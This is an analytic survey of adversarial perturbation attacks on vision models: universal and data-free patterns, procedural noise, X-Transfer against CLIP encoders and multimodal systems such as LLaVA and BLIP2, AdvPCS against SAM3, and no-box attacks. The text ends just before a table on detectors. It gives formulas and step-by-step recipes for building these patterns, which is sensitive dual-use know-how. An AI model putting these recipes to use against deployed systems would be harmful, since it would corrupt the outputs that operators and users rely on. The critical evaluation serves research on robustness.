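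The figure shows that NAT's generators fail on partly different images, since nine more attempts would gain nothing if they all failed on the same ones. But the overlap is large. If each new attempt were as strong as the first and independent of it, two would bring average accuracy down to about 18%. Forty attempts bring it to only 12.4%, so nearly all of the patterns fail on some images.

A fair comparison would give other attacks ten attempts too, for example by using BIA generators trained against different surrogates. Ten samples of random noise would also be a useful baseline, because an image close to a decision boundary is more likely to cross it in ten tries than in one. *NAT* includes neither. BIA's attention variant with DenseNet-169 leaves 20.8% after a single attempt, nearly as low as NAT's result after ten attempts with VGG-16.

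### An independent comparison

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests three of these generators under the same protocol, with a perturbation budget of 16. Its targets are all ImageNet models, so it measures transfer to new architectures but not to new datasets. LTP has the highest average success rate at 75.1%, followed by CDA at 69.6% and dSVA at 58.5%. These averages include five defended models. On the eight undefended models, the order is the same, with rates of 89%, 79% and 69%.

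This result is awkward for dSVA, whose main claimed advantage is transfer to different architectures. The dSVA paper reports better results than CDA and BIA on most such targets but doesn't include LTP, which is four years older. In the benchmark, dSVA narrowly beats LTP on the standard vision transformer (56% to 54%) but does much worse on Swin, another transformer (53% to 94%). The two attacks use different surrogates, so the gap reflects the attacks as a whole and not just their loss functions.

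Wang and colleagues found the same problem among attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. Several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer papers had left out of their comparisons.

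## Can one fixed pattern work on every dataset and task?

A universal perturbation can't adapt to each image the way a generator's output can, but it can still fool a classifier on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one for each of six ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 10. These perturbations changed the label predicted by the classifier they were made for on 78 to 94% of ImageNet validation images. On the other five classifiers, the fooling rate averaged 52%.

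The algorithm computed the main patterns from 10,000 images in ImageNet's training set. A pattern computed for the classifier GoogLeNet from only 500 images still fooled it on more than 30% of validation images.

The kind of image used to compute the pattern also matters. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the algorithm on the same GoogLeNet with 10,000 scene images from Places-205. The fooling rate was 28%, compared with 79% for the original pattern. When they used noise instead of photographs, the rate was 11%, about the same as for a random pattern. An attacker who has a network but not its training images therefore needs another objective.

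### Making a pattern without images

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, feed the network nothing but the pattern v and make its convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. The hope is that these spurious activations will also drown out the features of any photograph underneath. If mᵢ(v) is the mean activation at layer i, the attack minimises

−log(m₁(v) · m₂(v) · … · m_K(v)) = −Σᵢ log mᵢ(v)

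The logarithm makes doubling a weak layer's response count as much as doubling a strong layer's. The attack starts from a random pattern and clips it to the budget after every step.

GD-UAP, a later method by Mopuri and colleagues, replaces the mean with the Euclidean norm ‖lᵢ(v)‖₂ of the layer's activations. This favours a few strong responses over many weak ones. For example, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a mean of 1, but their norms are 4 and 2. GD-UAP also halves the pattern whenever most of its values are at the limit, which preserves its shape and leaves room for further changes.

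A pattern that activates a network when it is the only input may have less effect when added to a photograph, whose pixel values are much larger. GD-UAP's "range prior" therefore adds random noise to the pattern v during optimisation. This noise has roughly the average brightness and range of real images. GD-UAP still uses some images, testing the pattern on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset to decide when to stop optimising.

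Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use a few images, typically 64. For a small pattern, the change in a layer's features is roughly linear:

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. The attack looks for the v within the budget that maximises Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q over the images xⱼ, with q set to 10 in the main tests. With ordinary Euclidean norms, the solution would be the matrix's leading singular vector, the direction it stretches most. For a limit on each pixel, the method repeats the step

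v ← ε · sign(Σⱼ J(xⱼ)ᵀψ(J(xⱼ)v)), where ψ(z) = sign(z)|z|^(q−1)

Taking the sign moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed, as in FGSM. The best layer tested in both VGG-16 and VGG-19 was the pooling layer after the second block. This layer comes shortly before conv3.3, which works well for dispersion reduction. On VGG-19, 16 images gave a fooling rate of 56%. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20% with 128 images.

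In 2021, Chaoning Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of BIA, trained fixed patterns with a loss that minimises the cosine similarity between the network's outputs with and without the pattern, which requires no labels. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) goes further by using content from the pattern itself in place of training images.

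### What the missing images cost

The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet validation images with a budget of 10. Each pattern attacks the network it was computed on.

| Method | Images used | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | None | 13% | 13% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 82% | 81% | 56% | 47% | 44% | not tested |
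| GD-UAP | None | 86% | 85% | 59% | 45% | 41% | 30% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | Noise | 92% | 87% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 37% |
| Singular vectors | 64 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 52% | 60% | not tested |
| GD-UAP, training images | A subset | 93% | 92% | 84% | 78% | 76% | 67% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 79% | 78% | 78% | 84% |

All these patterns do much better than uniform noise, but that is a weak baseline because most of its values are well below the limit. Patterns made without images are only slightly less effective on the two oldest networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet, but much less effective on ResNet-152. When the attacker uses a pattern made for one of the six networks against another, GD-UAP with the range prior averages 45%, 7 points below the original algorithm.

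Mopuri, Garg and Babu also tested transfer to another dataset by making patterns against ImageNet networks and using them on networks with the same architectures trained on Places-205. The fooling rate of their method, Fast Feature Fool, changed by only 4 points on VGG-16 and 6 on GoogLeNet, compared with 19 and 25 for the original algorithm. They conclude that their patterns transfer far better, but the original patterns started from higher rates. Subtracting these losses from the published ImageNet rates leaves about 59% for the original patterns and 43% for Fast Feature Fool on VGG-16, and 54% and 50% on GoogLeNet, so the original patterns probably still fooled the networks more often.

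### The same objective on other tasks

GD-UAP's objective doesn't use labels, so it can be applied unchanged to networks for other tasks. Mopuri and colleagues tried it with the range prior on four segmentation networks. It lowered mIoU from 46 to 10 on a network based on AlexNet and from 75 to 59 on one based on ResNet-101. Random noise lowered mIoU by less than 2 points on either network.

They also attacked Monodepth, which estimates the distance to every point in a street scene. A standard score for this task is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. This score fell from 83% to 46% for the ResNet-50 version and from 80% to 66% for the VGG version. Giving every image the average depths from the training set scores 64%, so the attack made the ResNet-50 version, but not the VGG version, worse than a method that ignores the image.

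In all of these tests, the attacker computed the pattern on the network under attack. The tests show that one method for computing patterns works for several tasks, which is weaker than showing that a single pattern does.

### Procedural noise

Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* that many universal patterns look like the textures that computer graphics programs generate for clouds or marble. These textures come from short formulas, so making one requires no images or network.

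Their stronger version uses Perlin noise, a smoothly varying random surface p. The attacker adds up copies of it at finer and finer scales, then passes the sum through a sine:

S(x, y) = Σₙ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λ₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ₂), with n running from 1 to Ω

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

Here x and y are pixel coordinates. The sine turns the surface into bands, rather like the contour lines on a map. The four settings are the two wavelengths λ₁ and λ₂, the number of scales Ω and the frequency φ of the bands. The other version, Gabor noise, scatters small striped patches over the image. Each patch is a wave that fades out from its centre:

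g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos((2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω))

The settings σ, λ and ω control the patch's size, the spacing of its stripes and their direction.

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 patterns of each kind and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. The table shows how one Perlin pattern affects accuracy.

| Network | Clean images | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 70.6% | 13.3% |
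| ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 22.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.7% | 26.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.9% | 41.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 79.9% | 54.1% |

This was the best of the 1,000 Perlin patterns on Inception-v3. The median Perlin pattern left 42% accuracy and the median Gabor pattern 51%, while random noise that changed every value by the full 16 left 73%. An attacker without any model could expect only a typical pattern's result. One with a classifier could use it to choose a stronger pattern, since a pattern's success on one network correlated strongly with its success on the others. These figures aren't comparable with the fooling rates above because the budget was larger.

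The experiment also tests how often repeated attempts with random noise cause an error, a baseline missing from *NAT*. Inception-v3 misclassifies 22% of the clean photographs. For 47% of the photographs, at least one of 10,000 random noise patterns produced an error.

Co and colleagues suggest that the same patterns work on all five targets because the targets were all trained on ImageNet and have similar architectures and training methods. Shared weights can't explain these results, since there is no surrogate. Co and colleagues believe the noise resembles the simple features that early layers detect. They also report that it hides objects from the detector YOLOv3, which must locate objects as well as name them.

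### X-Transfer and its pool of CLIP encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim for a single pattern. The paper tests the pattern on many datasets and several tasks, using CLIP as both surrogate and target. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place matching images and sentences close together in one embedding space. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "an image of a cat" and picks the closest. Users can therefore change the set of labels by writing new sentences, without further training.

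X-Transfer lowers the similarity between each image's embedding before and after the pattern is added. For k encoders fᵢ, the loss is the average over images x of

(1/k) Σᵢ sim(fᵢ(x + v), fᵢ(x))

An attack on many encoders at once should transfer better, but running all of them at every step is expensive. X-Transfer keeps a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and uses a quarter of them, so 4, 8 or 16, at each step:

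1. Take a batch of 1,024 ImageNet images and add the current pattern to them.
2. Score every encoder in the pool and select the k with the highest scores.
3. Compute the loss on those encoders and update their scores.
4. Move each value of the pattern by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the average loss, then clip it to the budget of 12.

The scores follow the upper-confidence-bound rule, which comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts:

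scoreᵢ = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of encoder i's loss, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. A high Rᵢ means that the pattern doesn't yet fool the encoder well. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely selected. For example, after 100 selections, an encoder with R = 0.6 that has been selected 40 times scores 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08. One with R = 0.3 that has been selected 10 times scores 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26, so it comes first.

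Selecting one encoder per step from the pool of 16 worked about as well as using all 16 every time, with roughly a sixteenth of the computation. The selection rule matters less than the pool, since the rule averaged a 69.2% success rate on classification, compared with 66.9% for random selection from the same pool and 48.4% for an attack on a single fixed encoder.

### Results on classification and retrieval

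Huang and colleagues define success as the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives averages over nine CLIP encoders that weren't in the pool. "All eight" also includes CIFAR-100, STL-10 and pictures of food and traffic signs. The last column gives results for finding the right caption for a photograph.

| Pattern | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cars | SUN397 (scenes) | All eight | Caption retrieval |
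|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, from a segmentation network | 56.7% | 17.9% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 34.6% | 26.5% |
| GD-UAP, from an ImageNet classifier | 57.9% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.2% | 40.7% | 33.7% |
| Meta-UAP, from three ImageNet classifiers | 79.3% | 30.9% | 28.5% | 28.4% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| One CLIP encoder | 72.7% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 27.6% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 50.7% | 69.2% | 63.7% |
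| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

A larger pool of encoders helps, though most of the gain comes from the first 16. The older patterns come from their developers' files or code. GD-UAP's own experiments used a budget of 10, so its rows may slightly understate its performance.

The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the largest relative loss in accuracy that giving every image the same label can produce. A model with 90% accuracy that starts labelling every image "ship" still gets 10% right, a relative loss of 89%. The largest OpenAI CLIP encoder tested did nearly this, labelling 88% of the perturbed images "ship". On CIFAR-100 it labelled 99% of them "ray". The ImageNet result is more informative because the most common label there accounted for only 18% of the images.

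Huang and colleagues give no noise baseline, but their targeted attack shows that the effect can't be noise alone. The pattern in this attack moves image embeddings towards the embedding of a sentence the attacker chooses. With a pool of 64 encoders, CLIP scored that sentence higher than every real ImageNet class on 57% of images, averaged over ten sentences. When the team used the sentence as a search query, a perturbed photograph ranked about 168th of 3,900 images on average, compared with about 1,950th by chance.

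### Captions and answers

The team also tested four systems that combine a CLIP image encoder with a language model. These success rates are for the untargeted pattern from the pool of 64. They measure the relative drop in CIDEr for captioning and in accuracy for question answering.

| System | Image encoder | COCO captions | Flickr captions | OK-VQA questions | VizWiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
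| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The effect carries over to other tasks, but its size varies widely between systems with the same kind of encoder. BLIP2 loses two thirds of its accuracy on VizWiz questions, while MiniGPT-4 loses almost none. A larger pool of encoders doesn't always help here either. With 32 encoders, for instance, the pattern reached 45.6% on LLaVA's VizWiz answers.

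The targeted version sometimes controlled what these systems wrote. With the target "A great white shark flying over a bridge", BLIP2 described an image of a city at night as a photo of a shark flying over a city. A threatening target sentence worked less well, and LLaVA reported only luggage in a cityscape.

### How different were the targets?

Every X-Transfer target was a CLIP encoder or a system built on one. Huang and colleagues didn't test any ImageNet classifiers, ordinary detectors or medical networks, so the results don't show that the pattern works on every kind of model.

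The pools exclude the exact target encoders but include closely related ones. One target is a ViT-H/14 trained with the CLIPA recipe on the DataComp dataset. All three pools contain a smaller CLIPA encoder trained on the same data, and the largest pool also contains a bigger one. The largest pool also has encoders closely related to the targets trained on the MetaCLIP, WebLI and LAION-2B datasets. The five OpenAI targets are a better test of transfer because no encoder in the pools was trained on OpenAI's dataset, though all of them learned to match images with text from the web.

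The older patterns give some evidence of transfer between less closely related models. Meta-UAP was made with three ImageNet classifiers, yet it was slightly more effective against the CLIP targets than a pattern made with one CLIP encoder. GD-UAP's segmentation pattern also transferred, unchanged, to classification and retrieval. Neither pattern was made with a model that shares weights with the target, but without a noise baseline it is unclear how much of the damage random noise would also have caused.

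Modest adversarial training stopped most of the effect. X-Transfer's average success on classification fell to 13% and 7% against two CLIP encoders trained this way, with a perturbation budget of only 2.

### One pattern for every prompt

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvPCS, which was developed for a narrower family of targets. SAM3, a recent version of the Segment Anything Model, marks the objects a user asks for with a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a short phrase such as "red car". It first estimates whether the object is present, in the image as a whole and at particular places, and then draws its outline.

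AdvPCS mainly attacks the first of these stages. It lowers the presence scores for all three kinds of prompt towards the equivalent of a 1% probability. At each step it tries several versions of a prompt, such as synonyms or larger boxes, and targets the one that SAM3 still responds to most strongly. Box prompts proved the hardest to defeat, so AdvPCS gives their local scores five times the weight. For videos, it adds a term that disrupts the memory SAM3 carries from frame to frame.

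Zhou and colleagues computed the pattern for still images from 1,500 frames of one dataset, SA-CO, with a budget of 10. They then tested it on SA-CO and three other datasets. The table gives mIoU on still images.

| Dataset | Prompt | Average of three models: clean | Average: attacked | SAM3: attacked | EfficientSAM3: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CO | Text | 78.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
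| YouTube-VOS | Point | 60.4 | 12.8 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| YouTube-VOS | Box | 82.2 | 25.4 | 4.2 | 59.4 |
| MOSE | Point | 57.0 | 12.1 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| MOSE | Box | 76.7 | 27.3 | 8.0 | 54.8 |
| DAVIS | Point | 51.7 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 33.8 |
| DAVIS | Box | 80.8 | 23.9 | 4.0 | 52.9 |

The drop from 78% to 4% is on the dataset that the training frames came from. The attack remains strong on the other three, but the table includes only point and box prompts for them, so its results don't show how much of the difference comes from the new images and how much from the change of prompt. Results also depend heavily on the model. With box prompts, EfficientSAM3, a smaller relative of SAM3, keeps most of its performance, scoring 64 to 71 on clean images and 53 to 59 under attack.

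The size of the perturbation alone is unlikely to explain such large losses, although there is no noise baseline here. AdvPCS lowered SAM3's average mIoU on videos from 78 to 18, while AttackSAM, an older attack that the team adapted to make universal patterns under the same settings, lowered it only to 73.

These tests provide little evidence about targets the attacker can't inspect, because Zhou and colleagues assume access to SAM3's public weights. They report that patterns made against one model in the family also work against the others. However, AdvPCS relies on a presence score that ordinary segmentation networks lack, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may not transfer to those networks or even to the first two versions of the Segment Anything Model.

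## Can an attacker succeed with a handful of images and no pretrained model?

Except for procedural noise, every attack described so far needs a pretrained network. In the no-box setting, the attacker has no such network, can't query the target or see its training data, and holds only a few images. Li, Guo and Chen (2020) developed the first practical attack for this setting in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) considers this setting the realistic one for attacks on deployed face-matching systems.

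### Why twenty images make a poor classifier

The attacker in Li, Guo and Chen has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to be perturbed. The attacker could train an ordinary classifier on them and run FGSM or PGD against it, but the classifier would quickly memorise these few images and learn little that applies to others. Even with data augmentation, a VGG and a ResNet correctly classified only 68% and 64% of new images from the same two classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

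Li, Guo and Chen train auto-encoders instead. An auto-encoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a set of features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an image. It has to predict every pixel, so each training image gives it much more to learn from than a single label would. They tried four training tasks:

| Task | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction | An image | The same image |
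| Rotation | An image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | The upright image |
| Jigsaw | An image cut into four tiles and shuffled | The original image |
| Prototypes | Any image from one of the two classes | One fixed image from that class |

In each case, training minimises the squared difference between the actual and required outputs. Plain reconstruction does little to teach the network to tell the classes apart, but the prototype task requires it. If the classes are beagles and teapots, the network must turn every beagle image into the same beagle image and every teapot image into the same teapot image. The strongest version has one encoder shared by 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. These models correctly classified 73% of new images.

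An auto-encoder has no class scores to attack, so the perturbation needs a new loss. Let z be the auto-encoder's output for the perturbed image, x̃ the output it should produce, and x̃ⱼ a set containing x̃ and images from the other class. The attack maximises −log p, where

p = exp(−λ‖z − x̃‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−λ‖z − x̃ⱼ‖²)

This is cross-entropy with distances in place of scores, and λ is 1. For example, if the squared distances from z to the beagle and teapot prototypes are 2 and 3, p = 0.73 for "beagle". If the perturbation swaps the distances, p falls to 0.27 and the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31.

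The attack takes 200 FGSM-like steps on this loss, then 100 steps of ILA, which pushes the encoder's middle-layer features further in the direction the first 200 steps moved them.

### Results on ImageNet classifiers and faces

The table shows average accuracy across eight ImageNet classifiers. The budgets of 20.4 and 25.5 (0.08 and 0.1 in the paper) are larger than the usual 8 to 16.

| Surrogate | Budget 20.4 | Budget 25.5 |
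|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Classifier trained on 20 images | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Auto-encoder, plain reconstruction | 65.1% | 57.8% |
| Auto-encoder, jigsaw | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | 53.4% | 45.4% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, one decoder | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images | 39.2% | 36.3% |

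There is no random-noise baseline, but the 20-image classifier roughly shows the effect of an ineffective perturbation of this size, and the auto-encoders do far better.

At the larger budget, the prototype attack outperforms the attack on the pretrained ResNet-50, but the comparison favours the auto-encoders because the ResNet-50 attack used 300 steps of the basic iterative method without the ILA stage. Naseer and colleagues found when developing NRDM that more steps can make a basic iterative attack transfer less well. A stronger attack on the same ResNet-50 might well have stayed ahead.

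For face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, the attacker had ten images of two people. The targets were FaceNet and CosFace, trained on a different face dataset. Prototypes with five decoders were again the best no-box method, and against FaceNet they beat a pretrained surrogate. The jigsaw models failed to learn, partly because shuffling the tiles destroys the structure of a face.

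The accuracy of Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser fell from 100% to 34% at a budget of 20.4 and to 15% at 25.5. Perturbations made with ArcFace, a face model trained on millions of images, lowered it to 22% and 14% at the same budgets. The pretrained model's advantage is again larger at the smaller budget.

### Using only the first layer

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, return to the ordinary classifier but attack only its first layer. A network can learn the simple patterns that early layers detect from even a few images, if they are heavily varied during training. Their attacker trains a small ResNet-18 from random weights on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, about one per class. The trained network correctly classifies only 2.4% of new images, so a surrogate doesn't have to classify accurately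 to work well for this attack.

The attack changes an image x so that its early features φ resemble those of a guide image x_g from another class. Sun and colleagues then try to allow for errors in the surrogate's weights. Suppose the target's first-layer weights are w + wA, where w is the surrogate's weights and A is an unknown matrix. Then

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

An error in the weights therefore has the same effect as a change to the input. The attacker doesn't know A, so the method, called Error TransFormer (ETF), prepares for the worst small changes Δ and Δ_g:

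min over x′ of [max over Δ, Δ_g of d(φ(x_g + Δ_g), φ(x′ + Δ))]

Here d is a distance between features. The inner step pulls the two sets of features apart, and the outer step searches for a perturbation that keeps them close anyway. The argument relies on a suitable A, which may not exist for two networks trained separately.

The next table gives average accuracy on seven ImageNet classifiers and four CIFAR-10 classifiers, with PGD as the basic method.

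| Surrogate | ImageNet, budget 12.75 | ImageNet, budget 25.5 | CIFAR-10, budget 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.0% | 67.0% | 93.7% |
| Small training set, whole network | 58.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| Small training set, early features | 47.6% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Small training set, ETF | 42.6% | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| Full training set, whole network | 23.7% | 14.3% | 3.1% |

With PGD on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 25.5, the attack's success rate is about 3% below that of a surrogate with complete training data, which is the gap given in the paper's abstract. The gap is 19 points at half that budget, and also 19 points on CIFAR-10. Even at 25.5 on ImageNet, a stronger attack on the fully trained surrogate left only 9.7% accuracy.

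Most of the improvement on ImageNet at 25.5 comes from attacking early features instead of the whole network. ETF gains a further 9 points, but its main results also use a contrastive loss in place of plain distance, so preparing for weight errors doesn't account for the whole gain.

The results don't show whether ETF or the auto-encoder attack is stronger. Sun and colleagues conclude that ETF is, but they took the auto-encoder scores from the earlier paper, in which the seven targets averaged 87% on clean images, compared with 67% in the ETF tests. The auto-encoders lowered accuracy by 58 points and ETF by 50, although ETF left a smaller share of the original accuracy (26% against 34%).

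The small surrogate produced a stronger attack than the fully trained one against adversarially trained targets. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations with a budget of 4 fell from 56% to 29% under ETF and to 48% under the attack with full training data, both with a budget of 25.5. Sun and colleagues do not explain why the small surrogate did better.

### How many images are enough?

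Both papers report that their attacks still work with 10 images or even 2. The prototype attack improves with more images, including beyond 20. ETF also improves, and with 10,000 images it matches a surrogate trained on all 1.2 million, at least at the budget of 25.5. The rotation and jigsaw models seem to do better with fewer images. Li, Guo and Chen attribute this to the limit of 15,000 training steps, because small sets are easier to learn in that many steps.

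The auto-encoder attack needs fewer images than ETF but more computation, because it trains a new model for each small group of images. Attacking an image from another class requires training another model, while ETF can use a single surrogate for all classes.

### Drawing circles instead

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, do without training altogether. Their attack, HIT, comes from a group that includes three of BIA's developers. It needs only the image to be perturbed and works as follows:

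1. Draw 12 concentric circles, shrink the drawing and repeat it in a 6 × 6 grid. Call the result x_p.
2. Blur the original image x with a 17 × 17 Gaussian filter G, which removes fine detail.
3. Blur x_p in the same way and subtract the result from x_p, which leaves only its fine detail.
4. Add this detail to the blurred image and clip every value to within the budget.

In one line, with ∗ for blurring:

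x′ = clip(x ∗ G + λ(x_p − x_p ∗ G))

The weight λ is 1. Suppose a pixel's value is 120 and its blurred value is 110. If the circles' detail there is +60, the sum is 170, and clipping to a budget of 16 lowers it to 136. If the detail is −60, the sum is 50, and clipping raises it to 104. Wherever the circles have strong contrast, the clipped perturbation is therefore almost the same for every image, much like a universal perturbation.

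With a budget of 16, HIT caused errors on 89% of images across ten ImageNet classifiers, all of which had classified the originals correctly. A strong transfer attack averaged between 65% and 89%, depending on which of four pretrained surrogates it used. With a budget of 25.5, HIT reached 98%.

The paper compares this 98% with 69% for the auto-encoders, but the 69% is 100% minus the accuracy in the earlier table, so it includes images the targets misclassified before the attack. The auto-encoders' success rate on images the targets initially classified correctly must be between 64% and 79%. HIT is still clearly ahead, though the two papers used different images.

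Random noise of the same size probably wouldn't work as well as HIT. In tests by Co and colleagues, random noise with a budget of 16 had little effect on Inception-v3, while HIT with that budget fooled the same network on 90% of images. The pattern matters too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced HIT's circles with fine detail from photographs, such as one of a robin, the average success rate was only 26 to 39%. By contrast, leaving the original image unblurred lowered the success rate by only 4 points.

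HIT often makes a classifier give many images the same wrong label. ResNet-152 labelled 76% of the misclassified images "shower curtain", a class whose photographs often contain similar repeated circles. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same kind of dominant labels with universal patterns.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* notes that JPEG compression and similar processing can weaken no-box perturbations, which often consist of fine detail. But neither ordinary JPEG compression nor a 5 × 5 blur defended effectively against HIT. HIT's filter is wide, so its perturbations include fairly coarse structure, which mild processing leaves in place.

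Adversarial training helped more. HIT with a budget of 16 succeeded on 48 to 62% of images against three ensemble-trained networks and on 14 to 21% against three networks that filter noise out of their features. The noise-filtering networks already misclassified 9 to 15% of clean images. The attack also needed larger circles for these defences, so the attacker would have to guess which kind of target they faced.

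### Do the images come from the target's own classes?

In the main ImageNet tests by Li, Guo and Chen and by Sun and colleagues, the attacker uses ImageNet validation photographs. The target never trained on these images, but they show the same classes in the same style as its training data. The tests therefore show that an attacker can succeed with very little data, but not that the data can come from another domain.

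Sun and colleagues relaxed the assumptions in two further tests with a budget of 25.5. A surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabeled ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy to 18%, almost as far as one trained with labels. A ResNet-50 already trained on STL-10 lowered it to 16%. STL-10's pictures originally came from ImageNet, so this second test is not clearly cross-domain, although they present it as using images from outside the target's distribution. It is also not no-box as defined here, because the attacker has a pretrained model.

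In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks and found none designed for an attacker who has plenty of images that overlap little or not at all with the target's data. They think this situation is common in practice. For example, someone attacking an unknown medical classifier could easily get ImageNet.

HIT avoids the problem because it needs no other images. With a budget of 10, it fooled the bird, car and aircraft classifiers from the BIA tests on 39% of images. The ImageNet-based attacks had these success rates on the same nine targets:

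| Attack | VGG-19 as surrogate | ResNet-152 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction | 6% | 8% |
| SSP | 26% | 27% |
| CDA | 30% | 37% |
| BIA | 36% | 48% |

A drawing of circles does better than CDA and about as well as BIA with VGG-19, even though those generators were trained on 1.2 million photographs. It is harder to beat than random noise, and papers on cross-domain generators would be more convincing if they included it as a baseline. The best generators do much better, with BIA's earlier results with DenseNet-169 corresponding to a success rate of about 68%.

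The bird, car and aircraft classifiers are also a fairer test of HIT than the ImageNet classifiers, because Zhang and colleagues compared grid sizes and numbers of circles on the same ten ImageNet networks they report results for. They then kept the settings they chose for birds, cars and aircraft.

### Transformers

All the ImageNet targets in these three studies are convolutional networks. *MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) includes a vision transformer but uses "no-box" more loosely. Its attacker starts with a pretrained CLIP image encoder, fine-tunes it on labelled images from the target dataset's test set, and then trains a generator against it. With a budget of 16, this attack lowered the accuracy of three convolutional ImageNet classifiers by 57 to 60 points and of the transformer ViT-B/16 by 25 points. The best rival attack in the comparison, which used a ResNet-50 surrogate,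 lowered the transformer's accuracy by 10 points.

Surrogates trained on a few images may well do even worse against transformers, since this better-equipped attacker lost more than half of the attack's effect against them. The result is less informative about HIT, which uses no surrogate and so cannot have a mismatch between surrogate and target architectures.

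## Do perturbations made against classifiers disrupt detectors and segmentation networks?

Most detectors and segmentation networks have a backbone that was first trained as an ImageNet classifier. In the detector Faster R-CNN, the backbone turns the whole image into a feature map, and a small network proposes boxes that may contain an object. Another part classifies the features inside each box and adjusts the box's edges. A final step, non-maximum suppression, removes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict labelled boxes directly. A simple segmentation network such as FCN predicts a coarse map of class scores and enlarges it to the size of the image. Instance segmentation networks such as Mask R-CNN outline each object separately.

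A perturbation that distorts the backbone's features can damage everything computed from them. A perturbation can also act on a later part of the network, for example by suppressing proposals, changing box labels or producing false objects. AdvPCS does this by lowering SAM3's presence scores. An attack on a classifier has to change only one prediction per image, but a detector or segmentation network makes many, and some may remain correct.

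### Early results that seem to conflict

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked both kinds of network directly. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats every pixel or proposed box as a separate classification. It gives each target tₙ, whose correct label is lₙ, a random wrong label l′ₙ and then minimises

Σₙ [f(x′, tₙ, lₙ) − f(x′, tₙ, l′ₙ)]

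Here f is the network's score for a label at that target, and the sum covers only targets the network still classifies correctly. Detectors are harder to attack because perturbing the image produces new proposals, which the attack may not have covered. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened non-maximum suppression during the attack, which raised the number of proposals from about 300 to 3,000 per image.

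The table shows how each network's perturbations affected the others. The scores are mAP for the two detectors and mIoU for the two segmentation networks.

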